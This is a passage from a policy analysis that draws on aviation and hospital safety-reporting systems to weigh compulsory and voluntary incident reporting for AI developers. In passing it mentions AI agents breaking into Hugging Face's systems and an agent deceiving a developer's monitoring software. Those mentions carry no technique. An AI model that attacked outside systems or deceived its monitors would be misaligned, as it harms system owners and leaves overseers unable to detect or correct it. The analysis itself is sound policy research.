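Aviation has combined compulsory and voluntary reporting for half a century, so it can help show whether people who must report some events still volunteer others. The American voluntary system grew out of a near miss in October 1974, when a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system then existed for passing such a warning to other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

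### Who reports what in the United States

The main compulsory reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Under Part 830 of its regulations, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the Board of any accident, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. The operator must also report certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. As in the state AI laws, the duty falls on the company, and most near misses do not have to be reported.

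Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can report anything else to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential programme that NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter to clear up a point. They then remove the reporter's name and address, post back the strip of the form that carried them, and destroy the original. Selected reports go into a public database without identifying details.

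The phone call helps with candour because an analyst can ask about something the reporter left out. Hudson notes that investigators usually cannot do this with anonymous reports in *Drawing the Line*, which compares national reporting rules and was written for the Netherlands.

The FAA waives both fines and licence suspensions for people who report a violation to NASA within 10 days, because it treats a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude". The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or violations that reveal a lack of competence. The FAA can still record that a violation occurred, and somebody who breaks another rule within five years does not get a second waiver.

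The returned strip proves only that a person filed a report, so a pilot who writes two guarded sentences gets the same waiver as one who explains everything. The waiver gives people a reason to file but not to explain fully, so analysts have to get the detail.

Airlines' own Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) protect people who report from punishment by their employer as well as the regulator. American Airlines started the first in 1994. A pilot sends a report to the airline's programme manager, and a committee with members from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA decides whether to accept it and how to respond. Training and other corrections are meant to replace punishment. The committee should reject reports that involve crime, substance abuse, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

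By January 2009, 73 airlines had 172 of these agreements, 66 of them with pilots, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009). The airlines kept the records. FAA inspectors sat on the committees, but the quarterly summaries they sent to headquarters typically gave the number of reports without describing their subjects. The Inspector General's auditors asked to see which accidents the committees had accepted, but could not because of confidentiality rules.

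Airlines can also report their own regulatory violations to the FAA through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. The FAA normally forgoes a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reported it before the FAA found out, stopped it immediately, and fixed the cause. Finally, airlines pool data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS).

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives it | Compulsory? | Protection |
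|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB notices | Aircraft operators | NTSB | Yes | None for the operator |
| ASRS | Individuals | NASA | No | FAA waives penalties; NASA removes names |
| ASAP | Airline employees | Committee of airline, union and FAA | No | Correction in place of punishment |
| Voluntary disclosure | Airlines and other regulated companies | FAA | No | No fine, on conditions |
| ASIAS | Airlines | Mitre, a contractor working for the FAA | No | Restricted access |

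### What the report counts can show

NASA received about 400 reports a month, or 4,800 a year, in the early years of ASRS. NASA (2008) counted 45,603 in 2007, and the total reached 107,879 in 2019. It fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and recovered to 106,087 by 2023. Over the same decades, operators had to notify the NTSB of accidents. A narrow duty to report serious harm evidently does not stop people from voluntarily reporting near misses, at least when they have protection.

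But the increase doesn't show that people became more candid. Some of it came from the action programmes, which forward their reports to NASA. In August 2008, online forms accounted for about half of the reports that people sent to NASA directly but only about a fifth of all reports, so roughly three in five must have arrived by another route, most likely the action programmes. Online forms, introduced in October 2007, also made filing easier. The 2020 figure suggests that the count also partly follows the number of flights.

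People also file to protect themselves. The FAA warns users of the database that some people may report to reduce their culpability for a violation, although it thinks this is becoming less common. It adds that the database is incomplete because some people do not know about the system or do not think an event is serious enough to report.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Charter operators filed 2,079 reports in the programmes covered by the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, fewer than before. The foundation takes this as an encouraging sign that its members have fixed problems, but is also watching for "Reporting Fatigue". It cannot tell from the number of reports alone which explanation is right.

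People may also choose what to mention. Hudson cites a 1990 study by Trommelen at a petrochemical company, which found that the near misses people reported had different underlying causes from the accidents. The near-miss reports focused on hardware and design, with less about organisation and conflicting goals. Hudson attributes this to people reporting what they thought somebody would repair. An AI company's engineers could likewise describe every jailbreak in full but never mention that managers had cut the time for testing.

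### Denmark's compulsory system

Denmark comes closest to a natural experiment, because it changed its rules twice within a few years. In 1997, a freedom of information request forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and the national accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. Christensen (2007), one of the authority's directors, said in his talk *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level. Two years' figures are limited evidence, and he does not describe the earlier trend. But the fall followed a loss of confidentiality rather than a new duty to report.

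In 2000, the head of the air traffic controllers' association described the obstacles to reporting on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked for an explanation. The Danish parliament voted unanimously for a new law, which came into force in August 2001. It made three changes together:

- pilots, controllers, aircraft mechanics and airports had to report safety problems, and not reporting became an offence;
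- the authorities could not disclose the reports, and officials who did so could be punished;
- a person who reported within 72 hours could not face prosecution or discipline on the basis of the report, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

The law therefore punished people for not reporting, but it also gave anyone who reported on time the near-complete immunity that Cohen thought only a voluntary programme could offer.

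| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of operational problems | Reports on the old form | Up more than 75% in the first two years |
| Air traffic controllers' reports | About 15 a year | 980 in the first year |
| Aircraft coming too close together, as reported by controllers | About 15 a year | 40 to 50 a year |
| All reports to the authority | Half the 1996 level in 1998 | 3,617 in 2002; about 3,700 a year up to March 2007 |

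The figures in the table come from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Christensen, Hudson and GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. The best-known comparison, 15 reports against 980, exaggerates the change. Hudson quotes the head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control service, as saying that before the law, controllers reported only losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Afterwards, they also had to report runway incursions, departures from procedure and equipment failures. Reports of losses of separation alone rose about threefold.

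The rise in pilots' reports may have been mostly a recovery, with the law repairing the damage of 1997 but not clearly raising reporting above its earlier level. Suppose pilots filed 100 reports in 1996 and their reports, like everyone else's, had halved by 1998. A 75% increase would then bring them to about 88, still fewer than in 1996. Denmark does not give the baseline for its 75%, so the true figure could be higher.

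#### What else changed

Besides the change in its legal position, Naviair made several other changes, any of which could have increased reporting without a legal duty. It set up a new investigation department with six investigators and recording specialists, wrote to every controller and held briefings where they could raise doubts. It let controllers report from any computer with access to the system, told each reporter what the investigators had concluded, and showed groups of controllers replays of radar recordings twice a year. Compulsory reporting and immunity also began on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects.

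The duty to report and the immunity for those who did probably reinforced each other. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), which draws on an article by the same Naviair investigator, gives the example of a pilot who notices a controller's mistake. The pilot must report it, and the report will not incriminate the controller as long as the controller also reports. A controller who stays silent therefore loses the immunity if the pilot reports. Neither the duty nor the immunity would create this pressure alone.

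Incidents at AI developers have outside witnesses less often than incidents in aviation. Hugging Face saw the July 2026 break-in because the agents were attacking its systems, but nobody outside a developer sees an agent deceive the developer's monitoring software. In Laube and Böhme's terms, the chance of discovery is high for a Danish air traffic controller and low for an AI developer, so the same combination of reporting duty and immunity would probably bring in fewer reports from developers.

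Naviair also investigated every loss of separation, so it did not have to rely on controllers to write frankly. Its investigators collected voice and radar recordings, interviewed the people involved, and had to finish within ten weeks. A controller's report could be short and defensive and still be useful, because it showed investigators where to look. The American state AI laws require a similarly short statement, but not an investigation like Naviair's.

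The increase in reporting lasted. The authority received about as many reports a year in the middle of the decade as in 2002, with no sign that people tired of mandatory reporting. Christensen also presents as a success the campaign the authority began in autumn 2002 against runway incursions by private pilots, in which aircraft enter a runway without permission. Recorded cases fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Private pilots could have stopped reporting incursions, but the total number of reports stayed roughly level, so a general loss of willingness to report seems unlikely.

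Voluntary sharing also grew alongside the reporting duty. Naviair's investigators found that many hazards arose between pilots and controllers, for example when they understood a procedure differently. Naviair therefore invited safety officers from all the major Danish airlines to a forum that met twice a year, and decided to share the information it used in investigations. No law seems to have required this. It is a small piece of evidence against crowding out, since Naviair was itself under the new reporting duty. But Naviair does not compete with the airlines, and SKYbrary does not record how much the airlines told one another.

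### The European version

The European Union adopted a directive on compulsory, confidential reporting in 2003 and replaced it with Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff must report listed types of event to their organisation within 72 hours of learning of them, and the organisation then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. Each organisation and each country must also run a voluntary system for events not on the list. The same protections cover both systems, so a pilot can decide how frank to be without first working out whether an event is on the list.

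Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Governments must not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know of only because somebody reported them. Each organisation must write internal rules on just culture after consulting its staff, and staff can complain to a national body if an employer breaks them.

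The regulation leaves national criminal law in place, however, and aviation staff see much of the danger there. A promise from an employer or regulator is worth less if prosecutors have not made it too. *Procedural Justice for All*, a study of legal anxiety in European aviation, mentions a maintenance engineer who fought an eight-year legal battle after an accident. It argues that using safety reports to hold professionals legally accountable raises serious problems of trust.

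There is little evidence on how well the regulation works. Under the directive, mandatory reporting without adequate protection for reporters seems to have achieved little. FlightGlobal reported that an independent study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, found that every aspect of air traffic safety had improved except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol's deputy director blamed the lack of just-culture protection in most European states.

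In a later online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, where reporters have one of the strongest legal protections in any industry, 84% said they trusted their airline's just culture, but 33% admitted that they had failed to report safety information or had reported less than they should. In an earlier survey of pilots based in Australia, where just culture did not have the same standing in law, 57% trusted their airline and 53% admitted to under-reporting. The difference is consistent with the European law having helped, but the two groups differ in many other ways, and pilots who distrust their employers may avoid such surveys.

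### The action programmes that lapsed

Pilots at four US airlines withdrew from voluntary reporting within about two years. The safety action programme for pilots at Delta Air Lines ended in December 2006, and those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) explains that the FAA had set the programmes up as experiments, so each agreement expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it.

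In each case, the airline and the union disagreed about when the airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake. NBC DFW reported that the pilots' union at American accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. Airlines believed they could discipline a pilot who had reported an event if they had also learned of it another way, such as from a passenger or flight data. According to the Air Line Pilots Association, many pilots saw extra simulator training or an additional test flight as punishment. In Denmark, Naviair also retrains controllers and can withdraw their certification, but it says it never does so as a punishment.

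Pilots' pay and conditions probably played a part in the end of American Airlines' safety programme. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008) notes that the programme ended during contract negotiations. Billy Nolen, who managed flight safety at American, thought the problems would probably not have arisen without the renewal requirement. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, opposed dropping the requirement, arguing that the programmes depend on trust, which new people have to establish again.

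A court had also weakened the protection for Comair's pilots. In August 2006, a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. In the litigation that followed, a judge ordered the airline to release its action programme reports, and a federal district judge upheld the order because Congress had never made such reports confidential. AeroSafety World blames the end of Comair's programme on the argument over discipline, not on this ruling. But the ruling exposed the reports in the way that the Frontier Model Forum's members fear for their own messages. In 2012, Congress exempted reports that airlines give to the FAA from public-records requests, but the exemption does not stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own copy.

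The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98% of the information in voluntary programmes would disappear if reporters faced prosecution and penalties. The Foundation was campaigning for legal protection at the time, and its magazine, AeroSafety World, does not explain the basis for the figure. A better indication is that pilots left the programmes when they thought the protection had failed.

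Airlines had to report accidents to the NTSB before, during and after the lapses, so that duty cannot have caused them. Most of the programmes soon recovered. Delta's pilots agreed to return in January 2009, and by May US Airways had renewed its agreement and American was doing so. But Comair's mechanics, who had joined in 2008, left two years later. Their union called the programme dysfunctional and said it had no faith the programme would ever follow its own rules, according to AINonline's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010).

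This could also help the case for a reporting duty. Denmark's system has no expiry date, and neither a union nor an airline can suspend it to gain an advantage in a pay dispute. A purely voluntary system, such as the agreement among the Forum's members, lasts only as long as everybody wants it to.

### When leniency protects the wrong people

A programme can also fail in the opposite way, by forgiving too much. On 16 January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed while looking for an oil leak on an engine that two airline pilots were running at high power. Within a day, the pilots asked their airline's action programme to accept the event, and its committee did. The FAA's member of the committee, a former pilot for the airline, later gave the airline confidential information from another FAA inspector's complaint about the decision.

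The Inspector General thought that committees should reject all accident reports. The FAA and the NTSB investigate accidents anyway, so a protected report adds little to what they would discover, and the pilots in one accident had received protection before anybody knew its cause. Those pilots may not have deserved severe punishment, since the NTSB later named the airline's poor training of contract mechanics as a contributing factor, and the FAA sent the pilots letters of warning. The Inspector General also found that some committee members regarded the programme as an "amnesty program" in which any penalty would be wrong.

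The Southwest Airlines case shows the same danger for a company. A 2004 safety order required airlines to inspect the fuselages of certain Boeing 737s regularly for fatigue cracks. On 15 March 2007, Southwest told the FAA through the voluntary disclosure programme that it had missed some of these inspections. The FAA later alleged that Southwest had flown 46 aircraft on almost 60,000 flights without the required inspections since June 2006.

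The programme's rules required the airline to stop the violation as soon as it discovered it. The FAA alleged that the same aircraft instead made another 1,451 flights from 15 to 23 March before Southwest completed the inspections, which found cracks in six of the aircraft. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest knew that the aircraft were still flying and accepted the disclosure, so the airline expected no fine.

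Two other FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected and eventually took their concerns to Congress. In March 2008, a year after the disclosure, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, which Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The Transportation Department's inspector general told a congressional hearing in April 2008 that the FAA office had developed an overly collaborative relationship with the airline.

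Southwest disclosed the violation, as the programme intended, but the disclosure was incomplete in the most important respect, because the aircraft were still in service. The leniency depended on conditions that only the FAA office could check, and the office had stopped checking them. A safe harbour for AI developers, of the kind GovAI wants to test, would face the same problem if the official who granted it was also close to the company. Employees of the regulator, not a reporting system, brought Southwest's case to light.

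After the scandal, the Secretary of Transportation appointed an independent team to examine the FAA's approach to safety. The team still strongly supported the voluntary programmes. Nearly everyone it interviewed said that most of the information needed to improve safety would never surface unless people volunteered it. The interviewees came from the industry and the regulator, which both benefit from the programmes, but the Inspector General also did not want the FAA to go back to relying mainly on fines.

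### Airlines that pool their data

Most of this evidence concerns individuals. The voluntary disclosure programme does protect companies, but only from fines, and the information goes to the regulator, not to competitors.

ASIAS is the part of American aviation that most resembles a group of competitors sharing safety data. Airlines contribute reports from their action programmes and automatically recorded flight data, and Mitre, a non-profit organisation, combines them with government databases for the FAA. An executive board of government and industry members controls who may see the results. An airline can compare its own rate of unstable approaches, for example, with the industry-wide rate, but it cannot look up a named competitor's rate.

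This arrangement removes most of the embarrassment of admitting a failure, but it also removes the detail that would let one airline tell another about a specific fault the same afternoon, which is what the Forum's members most need. Much of the flight data comes straight from the aircraft, so a participating airline has less opportunity to leave out an embarrassing event than an engineer who must write a message. Airlines also compete mainly on price, routes and service, so their safety data probably reveal less to competitors than an AI developer's would.

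Pooling data does not ensure that anybody acts on it. In 2009, the Inspector General found that ASIAS could measure problems the FAA already knew about but could not yet detect new trends. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March, the NTSB reported that aircraft tracking data from October 2021 to December 2024 showed 15,214 occasions on which helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA already held the data, and pilots had also filed voluntary reports about such encounters, so more candour would not have helped much.

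The American airlines' pool began in 2007, decades after airlines first had to report accidents, and that duty has never covered most of what they share. The pool's survival shows that rivals can share near misses alongside a narrow reporting duty, but not how they would react if the law required them to report those near misses too. Europe offers a limited test. EU law already required airlines to report many near misses to their national authorities when the European Union Aviation Safety Agency started Data4Safety, a voluntary pool of data from airlines and others. Airlines still joined, possibly because the pool holds detailed flight data that the compulsory reports leave out.

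## Whether confidential sharing stays protected beside a duty to report: medicine

A judge could order Comair to hand over its pilots' safety reports because Congress had never made them confidential. Congress gave hospitals' safety reports that protection in 2005, but state laws require many hospitals to report or record the same events. Their experience tests whether a federal privilege holds up when another law requires a record of what went wrong.

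### State duties and a federal privilege

In October 2018, 26 American states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report certain events in which medical care harmed a patient, according to *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), from the inspector general's office of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Most of these duties cover a short list of serious events, but the details vary. HHS's guidance on the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), gives examples. Delaware requires certain surgical facilities to report within 48 business hours and keep the reports for five years. Maine requires a report and an analysis of the causes for the gravest events, lets hospitals report near misses voluntarily, and makes the reports confidential and privileged. Pennsylvania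 requires reports of both "serious events" and lesser "incidents".

The Act of 2005 added a voluntary channel through which a hospital may send information about errors, near misses and unsafe conditions to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO). A PSO is a private or public body that analyses its members' reports and shares the lessons with them. Health insurers and regulators cannot run one. In HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), one hospital said its PSO had warned members about a malfunctioning device, which the hospital then found and dealt with.

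Courts, regulators and disciplinary bodies generally cannot demand the information a hospital sends to its patient safety organization (PSO). People who knowingly or recklessly leak identifiable material risk a fine, which could reach $11,000 per violation in 2014, according to Kentucky Supreme Court Justice Scott's opinion in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014).

### How a document earns the privilege

The Act's name for privileged material is "patient safety work product". Most of it comes about in four steps:

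1. Somebody at the hospital writes down information that could make care safer, such as an account of a medication error.
2. The hospital prepares this account for the purpose of reporting it to a PSO.
3. Staff enter it in the hospital's patient safety evaluation system, the separate space where the hospital collects material for its PSO. The privilege applies from this point, so hospitals need not rush everything to the PSO to secure it.
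4. The hospital sends it to the PSO.

The privilege also covers the PSO's analysis and the hospital's deliberations inside the evaluation system. It never covers medical records, bills or other original records.

Whether the privilege applies depends largely on the purpose in step 2. If a hospital collects written statements from nurses who saw an incident to help its PSO look for causes, the privilege can cover those statements, but it cannot if the hospital's risk managers collect them to prepare for a legal claim. In either case, the nurses can testify about what they saw.

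A form that a hospital fills in to meet a state reporting duty fails the test for protection, because the hospital wrote it for the state. HHS has addressed cases in which the hospital also wants its patient safety organization (PSO) to learn from the event.

| Where the hospital keeps a form that the law requires | What the privilege covers |
|---|---|
| Only outside the evaluation system | Nothing |
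| Original outside, copy inside | The copy, as long as the original survives outside |
| Only inside | Nothing, and HHS considers this a misuse of the system |
| Original outside, with a new analysis of it inside | The analysis |

A hospital may not know on the first day whether a state rule will require a particular record, just as a developer may not know whether a model's deception meets the legal test. HHS therefore lets hospitals hold information in the evaluation system while they decide. If the state does require it, the hospital can remove the information and note the date, which ends the privilege. But once the hospital has sent the information to its PSO, it can no longer do this and has to write a new account from its original records. A cautious hospital therefore has a reason to delay its voluntary report until it has settled its legal duties. The trigger would delay a developer's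 message to the club in the same way.

### The nurse's report in Kentucky

Luvetta Goff died of complications from elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in 2011. A surgical nurse had entered a report in the hospital's evaluation system on the day of the event. When Goff's estate sued three doctors and asked for any incident reports, the doctors replied that the federal privilege covered the only report.

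The trial court denied the privilege and ordered the doctors to produce the report if its writer had been involved in Goff's care or had first-hand knowledge of it. The Court of Appeals thought the privilege covered only documents containing a "self-examining analysis" and sent the report back for a judge to check whether it contained one. In August 2014, the Kentucky Supreme Court rejected that test, which appears nowhere in the Act, but still ruled against the doctors. Kentucky's regulations require hospitals to keep incident investigation reports. Scott reasoned that the nurse's report was therefore an ordinary hospital record, wherever the hospital had stored it.

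The part of the Kentucky regulation that the court relied on requires hospitals to keep records, not to notify anybody. That was enough to defeat the privilege for a report that the nurse had entered in the federal system. HHS later explained that if a law requires a hospital only to send a report, and not to keep it, a copy that the hospital enters in the evaluation system afterwards can qualify for the privilege. Legislators therefore leave more room for a privilege when they write a duty to notify than when they write a duty to keep records.

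Univ. HealthSystem Safety Intelligence PSO and the American Medical Association (2015) urged the US Supreme Court to review *Tibbs*, arguing that the ruling undermined efforts to reduce patient deaths. The Court declined. However, the reasoning in *Tibbs* did not bind later courts because fewer than half of the Kentucky justices had agreed on it, as the Kentucky Supreme Court noted in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016). The court held in *Clouse* that documents made solely for a PSO are privileged, and that hospitals may store information in the evaluation system as long as they still meet their state and federal reporting requirements. The law firm Horty Springer (*Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, 2016) reads this as a retreat from the narrow view of the privilege in *Tibbs*.

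### The federal guidance and the Florida case

HHS issued its guidance in May 2016, between the two Kentucky rulings. In its view, Congress meant to protect the additional information hospitals create voluntarily, not the records they already had to make.

HHS was also worried that hospitals were using the voluntary channel to hide records they owed to the authorities, which is the opposite of the Forum's concern. Some hospitals appeared to be keeping legally required records only in the evaluation system, then refusing to disclose them. Others seemed to be destroying the originals so that only a privileged copy remained. HHS had previously held that such a copy kept its protection, and it now reversed that position. It did not say how many hospitals were involved.

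Amendment 7 to Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". Jean Charles Jr. relied on it in a malpractice suit against Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, which produced some of its occurrence reports and withheld others as privileged. The trial court ordered the hospital to produce the withheld reports, but an appeal court sided with the hospital. In January 2017, the Florida Supreme Court sided with Charles. It held that a hospital cannot create a privilege by choosing to put documents in the federal system, according to Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017).

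Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the US Supreme Court whether a state could override Congress's definition in this way. The petition quotes the Florida court as reasoning that state law required hospitals to create and maintain these records and that patients had a constitutional right to them. In October 2017, the Supreme Court again declined to hear the case. *Peer Review Not Protected*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, concludes that Florida hospitals must now write a report solely for a PSO if they want it to be privileged.

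Rulings since then have been mixed. In November 2022, a Florida appeal court ruled in *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles* (Nordby, 2022) that a hospital employee's "safety event report" was privileged and that the federal Act overrode Amendment 7. It asked the Florida Supreme Court to consider the question.

In December 2025, Kentucky's highest court clarified which hospital records are privileged, in a case about a patient's fall. It held that the hospital's root cause analysis was privileged in full, including the facts in it, but that the incident report staff wrote at the time was not, because state rules required it. Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports* explains that such a report is not protected even if it is entered in the evaluation system.

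Suppose Congress gave the Forum's members a privilege on this model, and a state required developers to keep a log of safety incidents. The tester from the earlier example records the pathogen wording and the four days it went unnoticed in her company's log, and copies the entry to the club. Under the Kentucky approach, the families of poisoning victims could get the log entry, though not a separate analysis she wrote for the club of why the monitoring had failed. But an analysis takes time to write, and rivals would most want the first rough account, which is also the kind of document most likely to serve some other purpose.

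The scope of any new privilege would probably also be uncertain for years. Twenty years after Congress passed the Patient Safety Act, courts were still deciding which documents it covered, and hospitals had to write their reports without knowing whether they were protected.

### What hospital leaders feared

*Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005), published in JAMA, reports a survey conducted in 2002 and 2003 of chief executives and chief operating officers at 203 hospitals in six states. According to HealthDay, Massachusetts and Colorado had mandatory reporting with some public disclosure, Pennsylvania and Florida had mandatory but confidential reporting, and Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system at the time.

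Most of the leaders (69%) thought that a mandatory system that shared information with the public would discourage staff from reporting errors inside the hospital. 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits, and 73% expected it to have no effect or a negative effect on patient safety. *Mandatory Error Reporting Discourages Disclosure of Information*, a news report on the survey, gives these figures, but its headline states the leaders' opinion as fact.

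The question combined mandatory reporting with public disclosure, so the answers cannot show how many leaders would have objected to a confidential duty like those in the state AI laws. The leaders were also predicting how their staff would behave, and had their own reasons to dislike disclosure. *Mandatory Error Reporting Worries Hospital Leaders* reports that the researchers acknowledged this bias and noted some evidence that hospitals become more accepting of transparency as they get used to it. Leaders in states with mandatory systems were more supportive of non-confidential reporting than those elsewhere, according to California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems*. Experience may have reassured them, but those states may also have had more willing hospitals to begin with.

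In 2018, HHS OIG ran a larger survey on the voluntary channel, sampling 600 general hospitals at random and receiving answers from 474. About 59% worked with a PSO. Of those, 83% said the legal protections had been a very important reason for joining, although 27% found uncertainty about the protections a challenge.

Hospitals that had not joined the voluntary scheme could give several reasons. About 87% cited workload, about 80% cited overlap with federal or state reporting, and nearly three-quarters cited uncertainty over data protection. These hospitals made up 40% of the total, so roughly a third of all general hospitals gave overlap with government reporting as a reason for not joining. In medicine, that overlap is at least as common a complaint as legal exposure.

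That evidence still consists of the reasons hospitals gave. A hospital with another reason for not joining could easily blame paperwork. Also, 61% of non-members said they were not familiar with the programme, so their views on its legal protections may not have been well informed.

HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) explains how the duplication arises. Hospitals send data on patient falls to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, which uses the data to adjust payments. One PSO said that those data were of little use for preventing falls, so its members had to collect a different set. Some PSOs and experts also said that hospitals were less willing to report events because they distrusted the privilege. These findings are based on interviews with five PSOs, four hospitals and a handful of experts and officials.

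### What hospitals did

The court rulings did not stop hospitals from joining PSOs. More than two-thirds of the members in the 2018 survey had joined within the previous five years, a period that included *Tibbs* and *Charles*. But this is a national figure, and the rulings would have mattered most in Kentucky and Florida. One PSO told HHS OIG that some Florida hospitals did not report safety information because they were unsure of the protections. The most direct test of the Forum's warning would be to count reports from the two states before and after the rulings, which HHS OIG did not do.

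California requires hospitals to report certain events to the state, but this narrow duty has not prevented a great deal of voluntary reporting. CHPSO, a PSO that serves Californian hospitals, received 375,472 reports in 2019. As with NASA's reports from pilots, the total does not show how frank the reports were.

Some hospitals seem more willing to talk about harm than to report it in writing. PSOs run meetings, called safe tables, where staff from several hospitals discuss things that went wrong. One PSO said that its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them, and that hospitals reluctant to submit reports of harm would still discuss it in a protected setting. If AI developers shared incidents only in conversation, their rivals would have no written description of a technique to test.

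Hospitals share much less when information goes beyond their own PSO. The Act also set up a national network of databases to combine anonymised reports from every PSO. In 2022, only 3 of the 44 PSOs that said they worked with hospitals contributed, and the network received 200,110 reports, while a single PSO told HHS OIG that it collected 500,000 a year. Some hospitals feared that HHS would punish them for what they shared, even though a contractor removes identifying details before the data reach the department. Contributions were also low because the network accepts only one data format, which many PSOs do not use, and because hospitals got little useful analysis in return.

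#### Events that hospitals did not report

There is better evidence on compulsory reporting than opinion surveys. HHS OIG twice had doctors search the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients for harm, then checked what the hospitals had done about each event. It published the findings for 2008 in *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012).

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
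|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered questions about | 293 | 266 |
| Events that state rules required hospitals to report | 35 | Not counted if the hospital had missed the event |
| Of these, events that the hospital's own systems had recorded | 4 | 8 |
| Recorded events that the hospital reported to the state | 3 | 1 |

In 2008, the hospitals reported 3 of the 35 events that state rules required them to report. Six of the 32 unreported events contributed to a patient's death. For 31 of the 32, the hospitals had no record that staff had noticed anything to report, so HHS OIG blamed failure to recognise harm more than reluctance to admit it. Hospital administrators said that staff often saw these events as expected side effects.

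HHS OIG estimated that hospitals failed to capture 49% of harm events in 2018, compared with 86% in the earlier study, although hospitals confirmed capturing only 94 of the 266 events. But they reported one of the eight recorded events that had to go to a state. Two of the unreported events had left patients with permanent harm, and two others had contributed to deaths. Hospitals did somewhat better with infections that had to go to a federal tracking system, reporting four of nine. Medicare can cut payments to hospitals that routinely fail to report to that system.

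The numbers are small, and HHS OIG counted an event as unreported if the hospital answered "don't know". Some staff had misread the rules. One hospital, for example, wrongly believed that a patient had arrived with an infection. The figures therefore do not show that seven of eight hospitals hid something. But they do weaken the Institute of Medicine committee's hope that a duty to report serious harm would be hard to evade because such harm is easy to identify. If hospitals overlook or misclassify deaths, AI developers will find it even harder to classify deception by a model.

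Hospitals also volunteered 7 of the 79 recorded events that no rule required them to report. This small count leaves out reports to PSOs, which the Act keeps confidential to encourage sharing, so the inspectors can't measure how much hospitals share voluntarily.

The figures also don't settle whether staff would stop reporting inside the hospital, as Weissman's hospital leaders feared. Internal systems captured more harm in 2018 than in 2008, at a time when about half the states had reporting systems. But the later study also counted events that hospitals found by means other than staff reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals most often found the 94 captured events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Neither method depends on a nurse deciding to report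 an event. Similarly, an AI developer's monitoring software could find more incidents even while its engineers became more guarded.

### Compulsory reports of near misses

Pennsylvania has gone further than most states by requiring hospitals to report events regardless of severity, including near misses, and it keeps the reports confidential. Cohen had thought compulsory reporting of near misses would be unworkable. GovAI's proposal would introduce a similar system for AI.

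In the 2008 sample, 21 of the 35 events that hospitals should have reported happened in Pennsylvania, as did all three that they did report. Those three were an allergic reaction, a fall and a pressure ulcer, and all caused only temporary harm. Hospitals in the other states reported none of their 14 events, although most were serious. Pennsylvania's broad duty therefore did not produce fewer reports than the other states' narrow ones, but its hospitals still failed to report 18 of their 21 events, and three reports are too few to support any further conclusion.

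A broad reporting duty also narrows what the federal privilege can cover. Under HHS's guidance, a near-miss report that a hospital writes because Pennsylvania requires it is not patient safety work product, though the same report could qualify in a state where reporting near misses is voluntary. Pennsylvania's hospitals therefore have to rely on state confidentiality rules for the required reports. If legislators extend the AI reporting duty to near misses, they would need to protect the required reports directly, because a privilege for voluntary sharing would no longer cover them.

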